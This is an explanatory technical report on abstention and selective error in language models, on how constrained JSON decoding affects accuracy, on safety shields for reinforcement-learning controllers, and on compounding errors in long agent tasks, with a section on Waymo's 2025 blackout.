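The table shows the average selective error for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The confidence score came from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right.

| Trained method | Average coverage | Selective error of the trained method | Threshold on the original model | Accuracy training, then a threshold |
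|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (reward of 0 for abstaining) | 56% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the original model beat two of the three methods without changing the model. TruthRL beat the threshold by 4.5 points, mostly by giving more right answers rather than by choosing better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate these two ways of lowering selective error at a fixed coverage. Of the questions that TruthRL withheld, 84.3% were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold based on how much the meanings of several sampled answers differed, so the two were about equally good at choosing what to withhold.

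Selective error, the share of given answers that are wrong, can fall even if a model gets no better at recognising its errors. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 40 answers, 84% of which are wrong. About 16 of the 60 answers it gives are then wrong, a selective error of 27%. If training also corrects three of those mistakes, selective error falls to 22%.

The quality of the confidence score still matters. When the researchers used the average probability of an answer's tokens, the model had got only 59.5% of the withheld questions wrong. Accuracy training also often made the unsupervised scores worse at ranking answers, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that rewarding right answers alone produces the most overconfident models. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training, which requires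 a set of answers labelled as right or wrong.

The evidence strongly favors accuracy training plus a threshold over R-Tuning and UCPO, but only modestly over TruthRL. Compared with three versions of TruthRL that had different rewards for abstaining, accuracy training plus a threshold had lower selective error in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Nearly all of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was better by 0.3 points. The researchers did not test larger models or agents.

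A threshold has a clearer practical advantage in controlling coverage, because a developer can change it at any time without retraining. Raising TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases, and sometimes in the wrong direction. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, raising the abstention reward r from −0.25 to 0 increased the share of answers Granite withheld from 7% to 78%. The reward was a poor way to set coverage in both cases, since it had either too little effect or too much. Adding a threshold to a model that already abstains helps only partly, because the threshold can withhold more answers but can't recover the ones the model never gave.

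### Stopping a chain of reasoning early

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a confidence score is available partway through, the system can stop a chain that is likely to fail, then abstain or start again. Suppose 1,000 chains of equal length would produce 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and a check at the halfway point stops 200 of the failing chains and 50 of the successful ones. If the system abstains on those it stops, selective error falls from 30% to 13%, coverage falls to 75%, and the system saves an eighth of the computation. A threshold applied after the answer would save no computation, but it could use the whole chain. The early check can use only the first half, so it will wrongly stop some chains in which the model would have corrected its mistake later.

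## Does forcing a fixed format make a language model less accurate?

A format restriction applies while the model is writing and can change the answer itself, whereas thresholds and abstention determine whether an answer is sent. Developers restrict the format because other software often has to read the output. A booking program, for example, may need JSON, a text format that puts named values between braces, such as {"answer": 14}, and one missing brace can make the whole output unusable. Asking for JSON in the prompt often works, but constrained decoding guarantees the format.

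### How constrained decoding works

Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no". For the first token, it gives "The" a probability of 70%, "yes" 20% and "no" 10%.

1. The software checks which tokens can still lead to a valid output. Here these are "yes" and "no".
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is called masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again. Here Z is 0.3, so "yes" gets 67% and "no" 33%.
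4. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete.

Over a whole output of T tokens, the probability of a permitted output Y becomes

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

where P(Y) is its probability without the mask and Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. No Z_t is above 1, so no permitted output becomes less likely.

However, the product of the Z_t differs between outputs, so masking can change which permitted output is the most likely. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time, and the format permits both. The model always follows the format after B, but only 10% of the time after A. Without a mask, 40% of all outputs are valid and start with B, while 6% are valid and start with A. With a mask, 60% start with A, because the mask doesn't change any probabilities until the second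 token. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking can differ in this way from choosing among whole valid outputs in proportion to the model's probabilities. Letting the model write freely and retrying until the output is valid would preserve those proportions, but it takes many attempts when valid outputs are rare.

Diffusion language models need a different method because they fill in several positions at once. If the output must be a number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, but choosing each character separately can produce "..". Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, avoid this by choosing among whole valid sequences at each step. On a test of writing correct requests to software tools, this raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always took the most likely option,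 and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random.

### The dispute over the first results

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with several ways of getting a fixed format. They either asked for JSON in the prompt or used "JSON mode", a setting some companies offer for their models. The tasks included school mathematics problems (GSM8K), a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names, and a choice among 49 medical diagnoses. The table gives average accuracy over several wordings of the prompt.

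| Model | Task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last letters | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Diagnosis | 44.1% | 55.5% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last letters | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Diagnosis | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |

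JSON mode greatly reduced accuracy on the reasoning tasks but improved it on diagnosis. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented errors in diagnosis. They traced at least part of the loss on reasoning to the order of the output. On the last-letter puzzle, every GPT-3.5 response in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning. Because a model writes from left to right, reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it.

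Will Kurt of .txt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding, published a rebuttal titled *Say What You Mean*. He objects mainly that the prompts differed. One JSON-mode prompt told the model that it "must use the tool" but did not name a tool or mention JSON. He also argues that JSON mode is a poor test of constrained decoding because it comes from additional training and does not guarantee a format.

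Kurt reran three tasks on Llama-3-8B with prompts that described the JSON format. Enforcing the format changed accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on tracking shuffled objects. The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so the gain there is about six answers. These results are good evidence against a large loss of accuracy but only weak evidence of a gain.

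How the researchers extracted the answers affected measured accuracy more than the mask did. Kurt scored one set of recorded free-text responses from the original study in three ways. A strict search pattern found the right answer in 35% of them, a second language model in 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns in 61%. The strict pattern missed answers such as "e-S-S-E".

*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a blog post about the dispute, accepts the rebuttal for Llama-3-8B but, as its title suggests, does not treat it as settling the question. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a stricter OpenAI setting that guarantees a specified JSON layout. Compared with free text, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 82.9% to 81.8% on shuffled objects, and rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on last letters. Each difference was smaller than the standard deviation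 across free-text prompts.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) retested the question in *JSONSchemaBench* and report that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4%, even on GSM8K. They also tested six format-enforcing systems on nearly 10,000 JSON layouts, most from real software. The best system could handle twice as many layouts as the worst. One system, Guidance, took 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the model alone, because it can skip running the model for some tokens that the format already determines. Another, Outlines, took 30 to 47. Guidance performed best overall, but Geng and colleagues released the benchmark through the Guidance project, so they, like Kurt, had a stake in the result.

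### Losses in small models

Two papers from 2026 report much larger losses in accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on personal devices. Each model received 1,000 generated problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Ray either asked for JSON in the prompt or enforced a JSON format with room only for the answer.

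| Result | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid format | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The size of the loss depends on whether right answers in malformed JSON count as correct. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points if they count because someone can still read them, but by only 1 point, which may be due to chance, if the receiving software discards them. Accuracy fell for both Qwen models but rose for SmolLM2, which had often failed to produce valid JSON when the format wasn't enforced.

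In another experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries in JSON. Its JSON was always valid, with or without format enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

Masking invalid tokens can't by itself explain this loss. If every output was already valid, the mask had almost nothing to block and should have left the answers nearly unchanged. Something else must have differed between the two conditions. For example, the enforcing software may have allowed only one order of fields or one style of spacing, while the validity check accepted others. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two programs enforced the format. The loss affects developers who use such software whatever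 its cause, so they need to test the exact combination of model, format and software they plan to use.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, examine what happens when the permitted tokens are very unlikely. A model that would otherwise begin with "The answer is" gives an opening brace little probability, but the mask forces it to write one. They measure the distortion by adding up log(1/Z_t) over all steps, where Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. A step adds 0.7 when Z_t is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

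If every permitted answer must start with the same opening, forcing that opening divides all their probabilities by the same number, so it favours none of them. The harm comes afterward, because the model has to continue from an opening it would hardly ever have written, often with no room to work out the solution. Reddy and colleagues give the example of solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a format that holds only the answer. The model returned valid JSON containing 27, the result of the first step (81 divided by 3), instead of the correct answer, 14.

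Their remedy is to let the model write a free draft, then apply the mask while it writes the final output with the draft in view. On GSM8K with a strict JSON format, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.24% to 39.0%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 49.36% to 73.92%. Across six models and four datasets, average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. A draft makes the required tokens more likely and gives the model space to reason, so the gain is good evidence for drafting but does not show how much of the original loss the mask caused.

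### Changing only the mask

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tried to separate the effect of the mask from that of the prompt. They used eleven open models, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers. For each format, they kept the prompt the same and turned the mask on or off. They compared three formats:

- JSON throughout: the model writes its reasoning and its answer in separate fields of one JSON object.
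- Two steps: the model answers in free text, and another model then extracts the answer and puts it in JSON.
- Late switch: the model reasons in free text, and the mask applies only to a short JSON answer at the end. In an earlier paper, *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had proposed this method, which uses a trigger token to start the mask.

The table shows accuracy without and with the mask for three of the models.

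| Model | Task | JSON throughout | Two steps | Late switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 42.1% → 71.8% | 76.4% → 77.1% | 74.7% → 77.8% |
| Llama3-8B | Last letters | 0% → 2.0% | 68.7% → 71.3% | 53.6% → 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 56.7% → 90.9% | 88.8% → 90.1% | 89.4% → 91.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Last letters | 75.6% → 79.6% | 72.1% → 73.5% | 72.0% → 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GSM8K | 91.2% → 91.9% | 91.1% → 92.6% | 90.4% → 93.9% |
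| Qwen3.5-9B | Last letters | 23.1% → 88.9% | 89.6% → 91.6% | 87.6% → 92.8% |

On these two tasks, the mask did not lower any model's average accuracy, but some of the largest gains partly reflect strict marking. Nguyen and colleagues counted valid JSON as a failure if the model put it inside a Markdown code block, even though much software accepts JSON in that form. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K with unmasked JSON and 86.7% with the mask, but it could solve most of the problems without the mask, since it scored 83.6% with the two-step method.

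The mask enforced the JSON format and also blocked answers that could not be right. On the last-letters task, it allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Blocking impossible answers helped Llama3-8B most. With the late switch, the four-letter rule raised this model's accuracy to 71.0%, from 53.6% with JSON enforcement alone. Some corrections only changed the formatting, such as "H E N E" to "hene", while others removed a wrong letter, such as "aaday" to "aady". The two-step method achieved most of this gain without a mask, reaching 68.7% by having another model extract the answer.

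For some models, the format and prompt affected accuracy far more than the mask did. With the mask on, Llama3-8B solved 2.0% of the last-letter puzzles when it wrote JSON throughout and 71.0% with the late switch. Kurt got 77% from what appears to be the same model using JSON throughout, but his prompt included a worked example and the prompt behind the 2.0% result did not.

### What the proof assumes

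Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot reduce accuracy if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the format permits the right answer, Y*. By the formula above, the mask changes the probability of Y* from P(Y*) to P(Y*)/Z*, where Z* is the product of the Z_t along that answer. Since Z* is at most 1, the probability stays the same or rises. It rises whenever the mask blocks a token that could have led the model away from Y*.

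In the experiments on these two tasks, the model always chose its most likely token. If an output is valid without the mask, each of its tokens was the most likely of all tokens and so is also the most likely of the permitted ones, which means the mask doesn't change the output.

If the mask also covers the model's reasoning, it may block the steps that would have led to the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on accuracy is then unpredictable. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step" on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.3%, but Qwen3.5-4B's fell from 62.2% to 55.6%.

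Requiring JSON throughout the response has the same problem. On the last-letters task, the mask cut Qwen3-1.7B's average response from 192 tokens to 73, so it evidently changed much more than the punctuation. Accuracy rose from 0% to 9.8%, but strict marking had given the unmasked responses no credit even if they contained the right answer, so the comparison can't show whether the longer responses reached more right answers. The same model scored 65.2% with the late switch and the mask.

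The condition about the answer fails when the format excludes the way a model would normally write it. Suppose the right answer is 89,000 and the format permits only digits. After writing "89", the model gives a 96% probability to a comma, 3% to a token of four zeros and 1% to a token of three zeros. After a comma, it always completes the number correctly. The mask blocks the comma and scales up the other two probabilities to 75% and 25%, so the model's most likely answer becomes 890,000.

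| Output | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 89,000 | 96% | 0% |
| 89000 | 1% | 25% |
| 890000 | 3% | 75% |

The mask raises accuracy from 1% to 25% if only the plain number counts as right, as the proof requires. But if a person would also accept 89,000, accuracy falls from 97% to 25%, and the mask makes the most common output ten times too large. The proof is correct, but it counts a right answer in the wrong format as an error. The developer can permit the comma and remove it afterward, or ask for plain digits in the prompt, which makes the model likely to write them without the mask.

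Nguyen and colleagues found a loss of this kind with film reviews. They asked four models to label reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and permitted only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. When they permitted only the two requested labels, accuracy barely changed compared with no restriction.

### Visible failures become unnoticed errors

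A mask can raise a model's accuracy and still make its valid answers less reliable. Suppose that, without a mask, 60% of a model's outputs are right, 20% are wrong but valid, and 20% are malformed. With the mask, 70% are right and 30% are wrong. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but the share of valid answers that are right falls from 75% to 70%.

| Measure | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
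| Right | 60% | 70% |
| Wrong but valid | 20% | 30% |
| Malformed | 20% | 0% |
| Coverage | 80% | 100% |
| Selective error | 25% | 30% |

The receiving software rejects malformed output, so a format failure works as an unplanned abstention. In long tasks, it can also signal that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The mask replaces 20 rejected outputs per hundred with 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones that pass the format check. By Chow's rule, this is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses fewer points than a right answer gains. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, the score for those 20 outputs falls from 0 to −20.

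Without a mask, the system can also retry after a malformed output. If every attempt had the same chances as in the example, retrying until the output was valid would give 75% right answers and 25% wrong ones, after an average of 1.25 attempts. That is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the mask. The advantage would shrink if malformed outputs came mostly from hard questions, and a model that always picks its most likely token would repeat the same failure.

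In Ray's main experiment, enforcing the format eliminated malformed outputs, which had been 38.5% of the total, and the share of outputs that were valid in format but wrong rose by 39.4 percentage points. The error rate among valid outputs (selective error) rose from about 80% to 89%. A team that monitored only JSON validity would have seen it improve from 61.5% to 100%. Ray therefore recommends reporting the share of valid but wrong outputs separately.

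A developer can keep the warning that malformed outputs provide by letting the model write without a mask first and using the mask only to repair those outputs. In the example, 75% of the outputs that were valid from the start are right. If the mask leaves those unchanged, only half of the repaired outputs are right, so the system could send the repaired ones to a person for checking.

### Formats that cost least

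Letting a model reason freely and then format its answer has given the best results. With the mask on, switching to JSON after the reasoning was more accurate than using JSON throughout for eight of nine models on GSM8K, and equally accurate for the other. On last letters, it was more accurate for nine of ten models. The difference was 55 points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in that comparison. Tam and colleagues similarly found that converting a free-text answer to JSON in a separate step was nearly as accurate as free text for most models.

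Ray compared several formats in a smaller experiment on four models, with 20 examples for each type of task. Enforced JSON with only an answer field gave 26.8% accuracy. Adding a field for a short explanation raised this to 36.5%, and formatting the answer after free reasoning raised it to 40.7%, with every output valid. The late switch needs little extra computation. It added fewer than 15 tokens in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, while the two-step method requires a second model run. If a program needs everything in one JSON object, the reasoning field should come before the answer.

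A fixed list of answers suits classification well if it contains the labels the prompt requests. It should also include an option such as "unknown". For the AIME problems, the mask permitted only whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model had to give a number even when it could not solve the problem.

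## What does limiting its actions cost a machine that controls something physical?

A language model that is unsure can write "I don't know" and stop, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) keeps moving whatever its controller does. Any limit on such a machine must therefore leave it at least one safe action at every moment.

These limits matter most for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulator or on the real machine. Without limits, such a controller may have to crash before it learns to avoid crashing. Even after training, it may choose a dangerous action in a situation it has rarely met.

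### A car keeping its distance

Suppose a learned controller has to follow another car. Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m apart. Once a second, the controller chooses one of five actions, from accelerating at 2 m/s² to braking fully. An action is safe if the car could still stop in time afterwards, even if the car in front started braking as hard as possible right now. With one-second steps, this means

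v + a/2 + (v + a)²/(2b) ≤ g + u²/(2B)

- v and u are the speeds of the following and the leading car, and g is the gap between them.
- a is the acceleration that the controller chooses for the next second.
- b is the braking that the following car can rely on, and B is the hardest braking of the leading car.

The left side is the distance the following car needs to stop. The right side is the gap plus the leading car's stopping distance. If B is 8 m/s², the right side is 40 + 25 = 65 m.

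| Action | Distance needed, b = 5 m/s² | Safe? | Distance needed, b = 4 m/s² | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 69.4 m | No | 81.5 m | No |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 64.6 m | Yes | 75.6 m | No |
| Hold speed | 60.0 m | Yes | 70.0 m | No |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 51.4 m | Yes | 59.5 m | Yes |
| Brake fully | 40.0 m | Yes | 50.0 m | Yes |

A cautious engineer might assume b is 4 instead of 5, in case the road is wet. On a dry road, the limit then blocks two safe actions, and the car has to slow down. To hold 20 m/s, it needs a gap of 45 m instead of 35 m. If all cars are 5 m long and keep this speed and gap, a lane carries 1,440 cars an hour instead of 1,800.

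Overestimating how hard the car can brake is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the limit is based on braking at 5 m/s², but the car's brakes are worn and can slow it at only 3 m/s². If the car follows at the permitted distance of 35 m and the leading car brakes fully, the following car hits it at about 45 km/h, even though every action passed the check.

### Four ways to keep to safe actions

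Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 47 studies and sorted their methods into three types.

- Masking removes the unsafe actions before the controller chooses. It works like the token mask in constrained decoding and scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions.
- Replacement lets the controller choose freely, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action. This can be a random safe action or a fixed fail-safe one, such as full braking.
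- Projection swaps an unsafe choice for the safe action nearest to it.

Suppose b is 5, so only the strongest acceleration is unsafe, and the controller prefers it. The table shows how often the car would take each action.

| Action | No limit | Masking | Random replacement | Fail-safe replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 20% | 50% | 35% | 20% | 80% |
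| Hold speed | 10% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 5% | 12.5% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Brake fully | 5% | 12.5% | 20% | 65% | 5% |

Fail-safe replacement gives a jerky ride because it replaces slightly excessive acceleration with full braking. Projection changes the controller's action the least, but it often takes the car to the edge of what is safe. If the car accelerates at 1 m/s² while the car ahead keeps its speed, a second later even holding speed is unsafe, and the car has to brake. Krasowski and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where a few unsafe choices in a row quickly left very few safe actions.

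A fourth method hands over control for longer than one step. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller drives only while the machine is in a state from which a simple, verified controller could keep it safe. Before the machine leaves that region, a monitor switches to the simple controller. In the example, this controller might brake until the gap is 50 m and then hand back control. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the simple controller but not the learned one, which is the kind of arrangement Floridi recommends. However, while the simple controller is in charge, the car drives no better than that controller can.

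The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Replacement needs only one safe action, which a fail-safe controller can supply at once. Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, or at least a large part of it. This is easy to compute with five actions but hard when the controller can pick any acceleration. The continuous masking method that Krasowski and colleagues propose requires the permitted range to have the same midpoint as the full range. If the car can choose anything from −5 to +2 m/s² and the safe limit is +1.08, this method permits only −4.08 to +1.08. It therefore forbids the hardest braking, even though it is safe here. Projection has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Small rounding errors sometimes left that problem without a solution, so projection also needed a backup method.

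### What the safety model has to get right

All four methods depend on a model of what is safe. To guarantee safety, the model may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. It therefore usually permits fewer actions than are actually safe, and the safe actions it rejects are false refusals. Krasowski and colleagues give the extreme example of a vehicle so cautious that it stands at the side of the road forever. The machine also has to observe its surroundings correctly, because a perfect braking formula doesn't help if the sensor reads a gap of 25 m as 40 m.

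*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute such a limit automatically. Its "shield" uses a safety rule and a rough model of the surroundings to identify actions that could later lead to a violation. The shield can either mask those actions before the controller chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. The tank could gain up to 6 litres in that time, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Often the tank would gain much less, and if water flowed in and out at 1 litre a second, the level would not change.

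Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a safety violation, so all the unnecessary caution comes from the model. If an engineer could show that at most 1 litre a second flows into the tank, the shield would allow the valve to open when the tank is fuller, without reducing safety.

### Effects on performance and learning

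A limit might be expected to slow learning, since the controller can try fewer things. Alshiekh and colleagues mostly found the opposite in simulations:

- In two grid worlds, where a robot visits marked squares in order, shielded robots tended to learn faster. Only the unshielded ones ran up negative scores.
- A simulated car that learned to drive around a block improved faster with a shield and never crashed. Without one, it was still crashing at the end of training.
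- In the water tank, controllers found the best strategy with or without a shield, but considerably sooner with one.
- In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations of two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the score.

A shielded learner spends less time on actions that end in a crash and can learn more from each step. When the shield in the grid worlds rejected an action, the robot could update its estimates for both that action and its replacement. If the robot ranked its top three actions and the shield took the first safe one, a single step could update up to four estimates. However, the problems tested were small, and in the grid worlds the shield had an exact model of the surroundings.

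Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated balancing tasks, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. On the easier task, keeping a pendulum upright, most trained controllers scored about the same with or without limits. The harder task was to hold a drone in position despite disturbances. The table shows the average reward after training for three of the algorithms. Values closer to zero are better.

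| Algorithm | No limit | Violation rate, no limit | Masking | Random replacement | Fail-safe replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, any action in a range | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 |

The violation rate was zero with every limit. In the first two rows, every limit also greatly improved the reward. In the last row, the unrestricted controller had learned to fly safely, and most of the limits lowered its reward. Results varied a lot between runs, so the small gap there between random replacement and no limit means little. No method was best for every algorithm, though replacement did best on average.

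The tasks tested favour limits, because a drone that has to hold its position does well by staying in the safe region, so the safest behaviour is nearly the same as the best-performing behaviour. A car that has to arrive quickly gains by driving faster and closer to other vehicles, which a safety limit prevents. Krasowski and colleagues accept that safety and performance often conflict in this way. Their results are good evidence that limits can help a controller learn, but little evidence of how much limits would reduce a car's performance in traffic.

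The way a controller learns from corrections can matter as much as the choice of method. Krasowski and colleagues got the best results by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the limit intervened. With this penalty, random replacement matched the unrestricted controller's −0.11 in the last row. But in the larger grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, robots trained with penalties learned a longer route than necessary. Perhaps a penalty trains a controller to keep well away from the boundary, which suits a hovering drone but not a robot whose shortest path runs past an obstacle. Training the controller as if it had chosen the corrected action could also make it perform worse. With projection and PPO on the pendulum, this lowered the reward from −0.06 to −1.14, because PPO is designed to learn from the controller's own choices.

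Writing the safety model also takes expert work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. In one test world the agent crosses slippery ground near lava, and in the other an adversary chases it. The paper compares unshielded training with training under shields that tolerate different levels of risk. It reports that a shield built for the worst possible adversary lets the agent learn its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error. The tool removes much of the labour where a simulator already defines everything that can happen, but nobody has such a definition for a real road.

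### Limiting the numbers inside a neural network

Even a well-trained controller can fail because of its hardware. A stray particle can flip a single bit in a processor and turn a small number into a huge one. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents a remedy called Ranger, which restricts the range of values passed between a network's layers.

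Ranger first runs the network on part of its training data and records the largest value in each layer it will protect. When the network is in use, Ranger cuts any larger value back to that maximum. In one test, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91°. The correction does not have to be exact, because neural networks tolerate small errors.

Chen and colleagues flipped bits at random in eight networks and counted how often this corrupted the output. For the steering networks, they averaged the results over four thresholds for a serious deviation, ranging from 15° to 120°.

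| Networks | Faults that corrupted the output | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Two steering networks | 23.76% | 2.49% |

Ranger did not make any of the networks less accurate. It added 0.53% to the number of calculations and about 2% to the measured running time, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. Running everything three times and taking a vote would correct all such faults, but it would add 200% to the number of calculations. The exact rates may differ in other settings, because the tests used only ten inputs per network and relied on the assumption that other hardware protects the memory.

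Cutting an excessive value back to the maximum, which is a form of projection, worked much better than setting it to zero. When Chen and colleagues used zeros in one classifier, it got three of five images wrong.

A tighter limit corrects more faults but starts to reduce accuracy in normal operation. For a retrained version of one steering network, the researchers lowered the limit to cover 99.9% of the recorded numbers. The share of faults that caused a deviation of more than 120° fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. The average steering error without any fault rose from 2.65° to 2.88°, which they call a marginal loss. But the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rose by 41%, so some frames must have become much worse. Because hardware faults are rare and the loss of accuracy affects normal driving, the tighter limit makes sense only where faults are unusually common.

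### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that cars froze during rides and disrupted traffic.

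The cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some added to the congestion while they waited for a reply. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

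Waymo did not say how many requests it received or how long cars waited, but an example shows how quickly such a rule can fail. Suppose a support team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally gets 8. If an outage raises the number of requests to 35 a minute, the backlog grows by 15 a minute. After ten minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes.

For a single car, stopping to ask is a sensible fallback. It depends on few cars needing it at the same time, but a power cut affects all of them together. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some of the taxis blocked each other. Staff might have had to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Engineers often define safety as not causing a collision, and a stationary car usually meets that definition even while it blocks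 a junction that a fire engine needs to cross.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives its whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews. The outage information improves the car's model of its situation, much as information that the road is dry lets the car in the example follow more closely. Fewer checks could also let more wrong decisions through, and Waymo's account gives no figures for how often the checks had prevented one.

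## Can small steps, votes and automatic checks keep a long task free of errors?

A small chance of error at each step can ruin a long task when later steps build on earlier mistakes. An agent that copies a wrong figure into a spreadsheet at step 5 may still be using it at step 500, whereas a robotaxi that brakes a little late can often correct this a second later. Developers try to prevent lasting errors by giving each model call less to do and having several calls vote on the result. They can also release only outputs that pass an automatic check.

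### How errors compound

If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error spoils the task, the chance of completing s steps correctly is pˢ. With 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task has a 37% chance of success.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

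An agent that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22, so the length of task it can handle depends heavily on the success rate a user demands. To have a 90% chance of completing a million steps, an agent could make only about one error per ten million steps.

Real agents fail less evenly than this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business for a long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model lost track of the business in some runs and rarely recovered. Errors also affect later steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse a faulty table or a wrong ID as if it were correct, so the final result is internally consistent but wrong.

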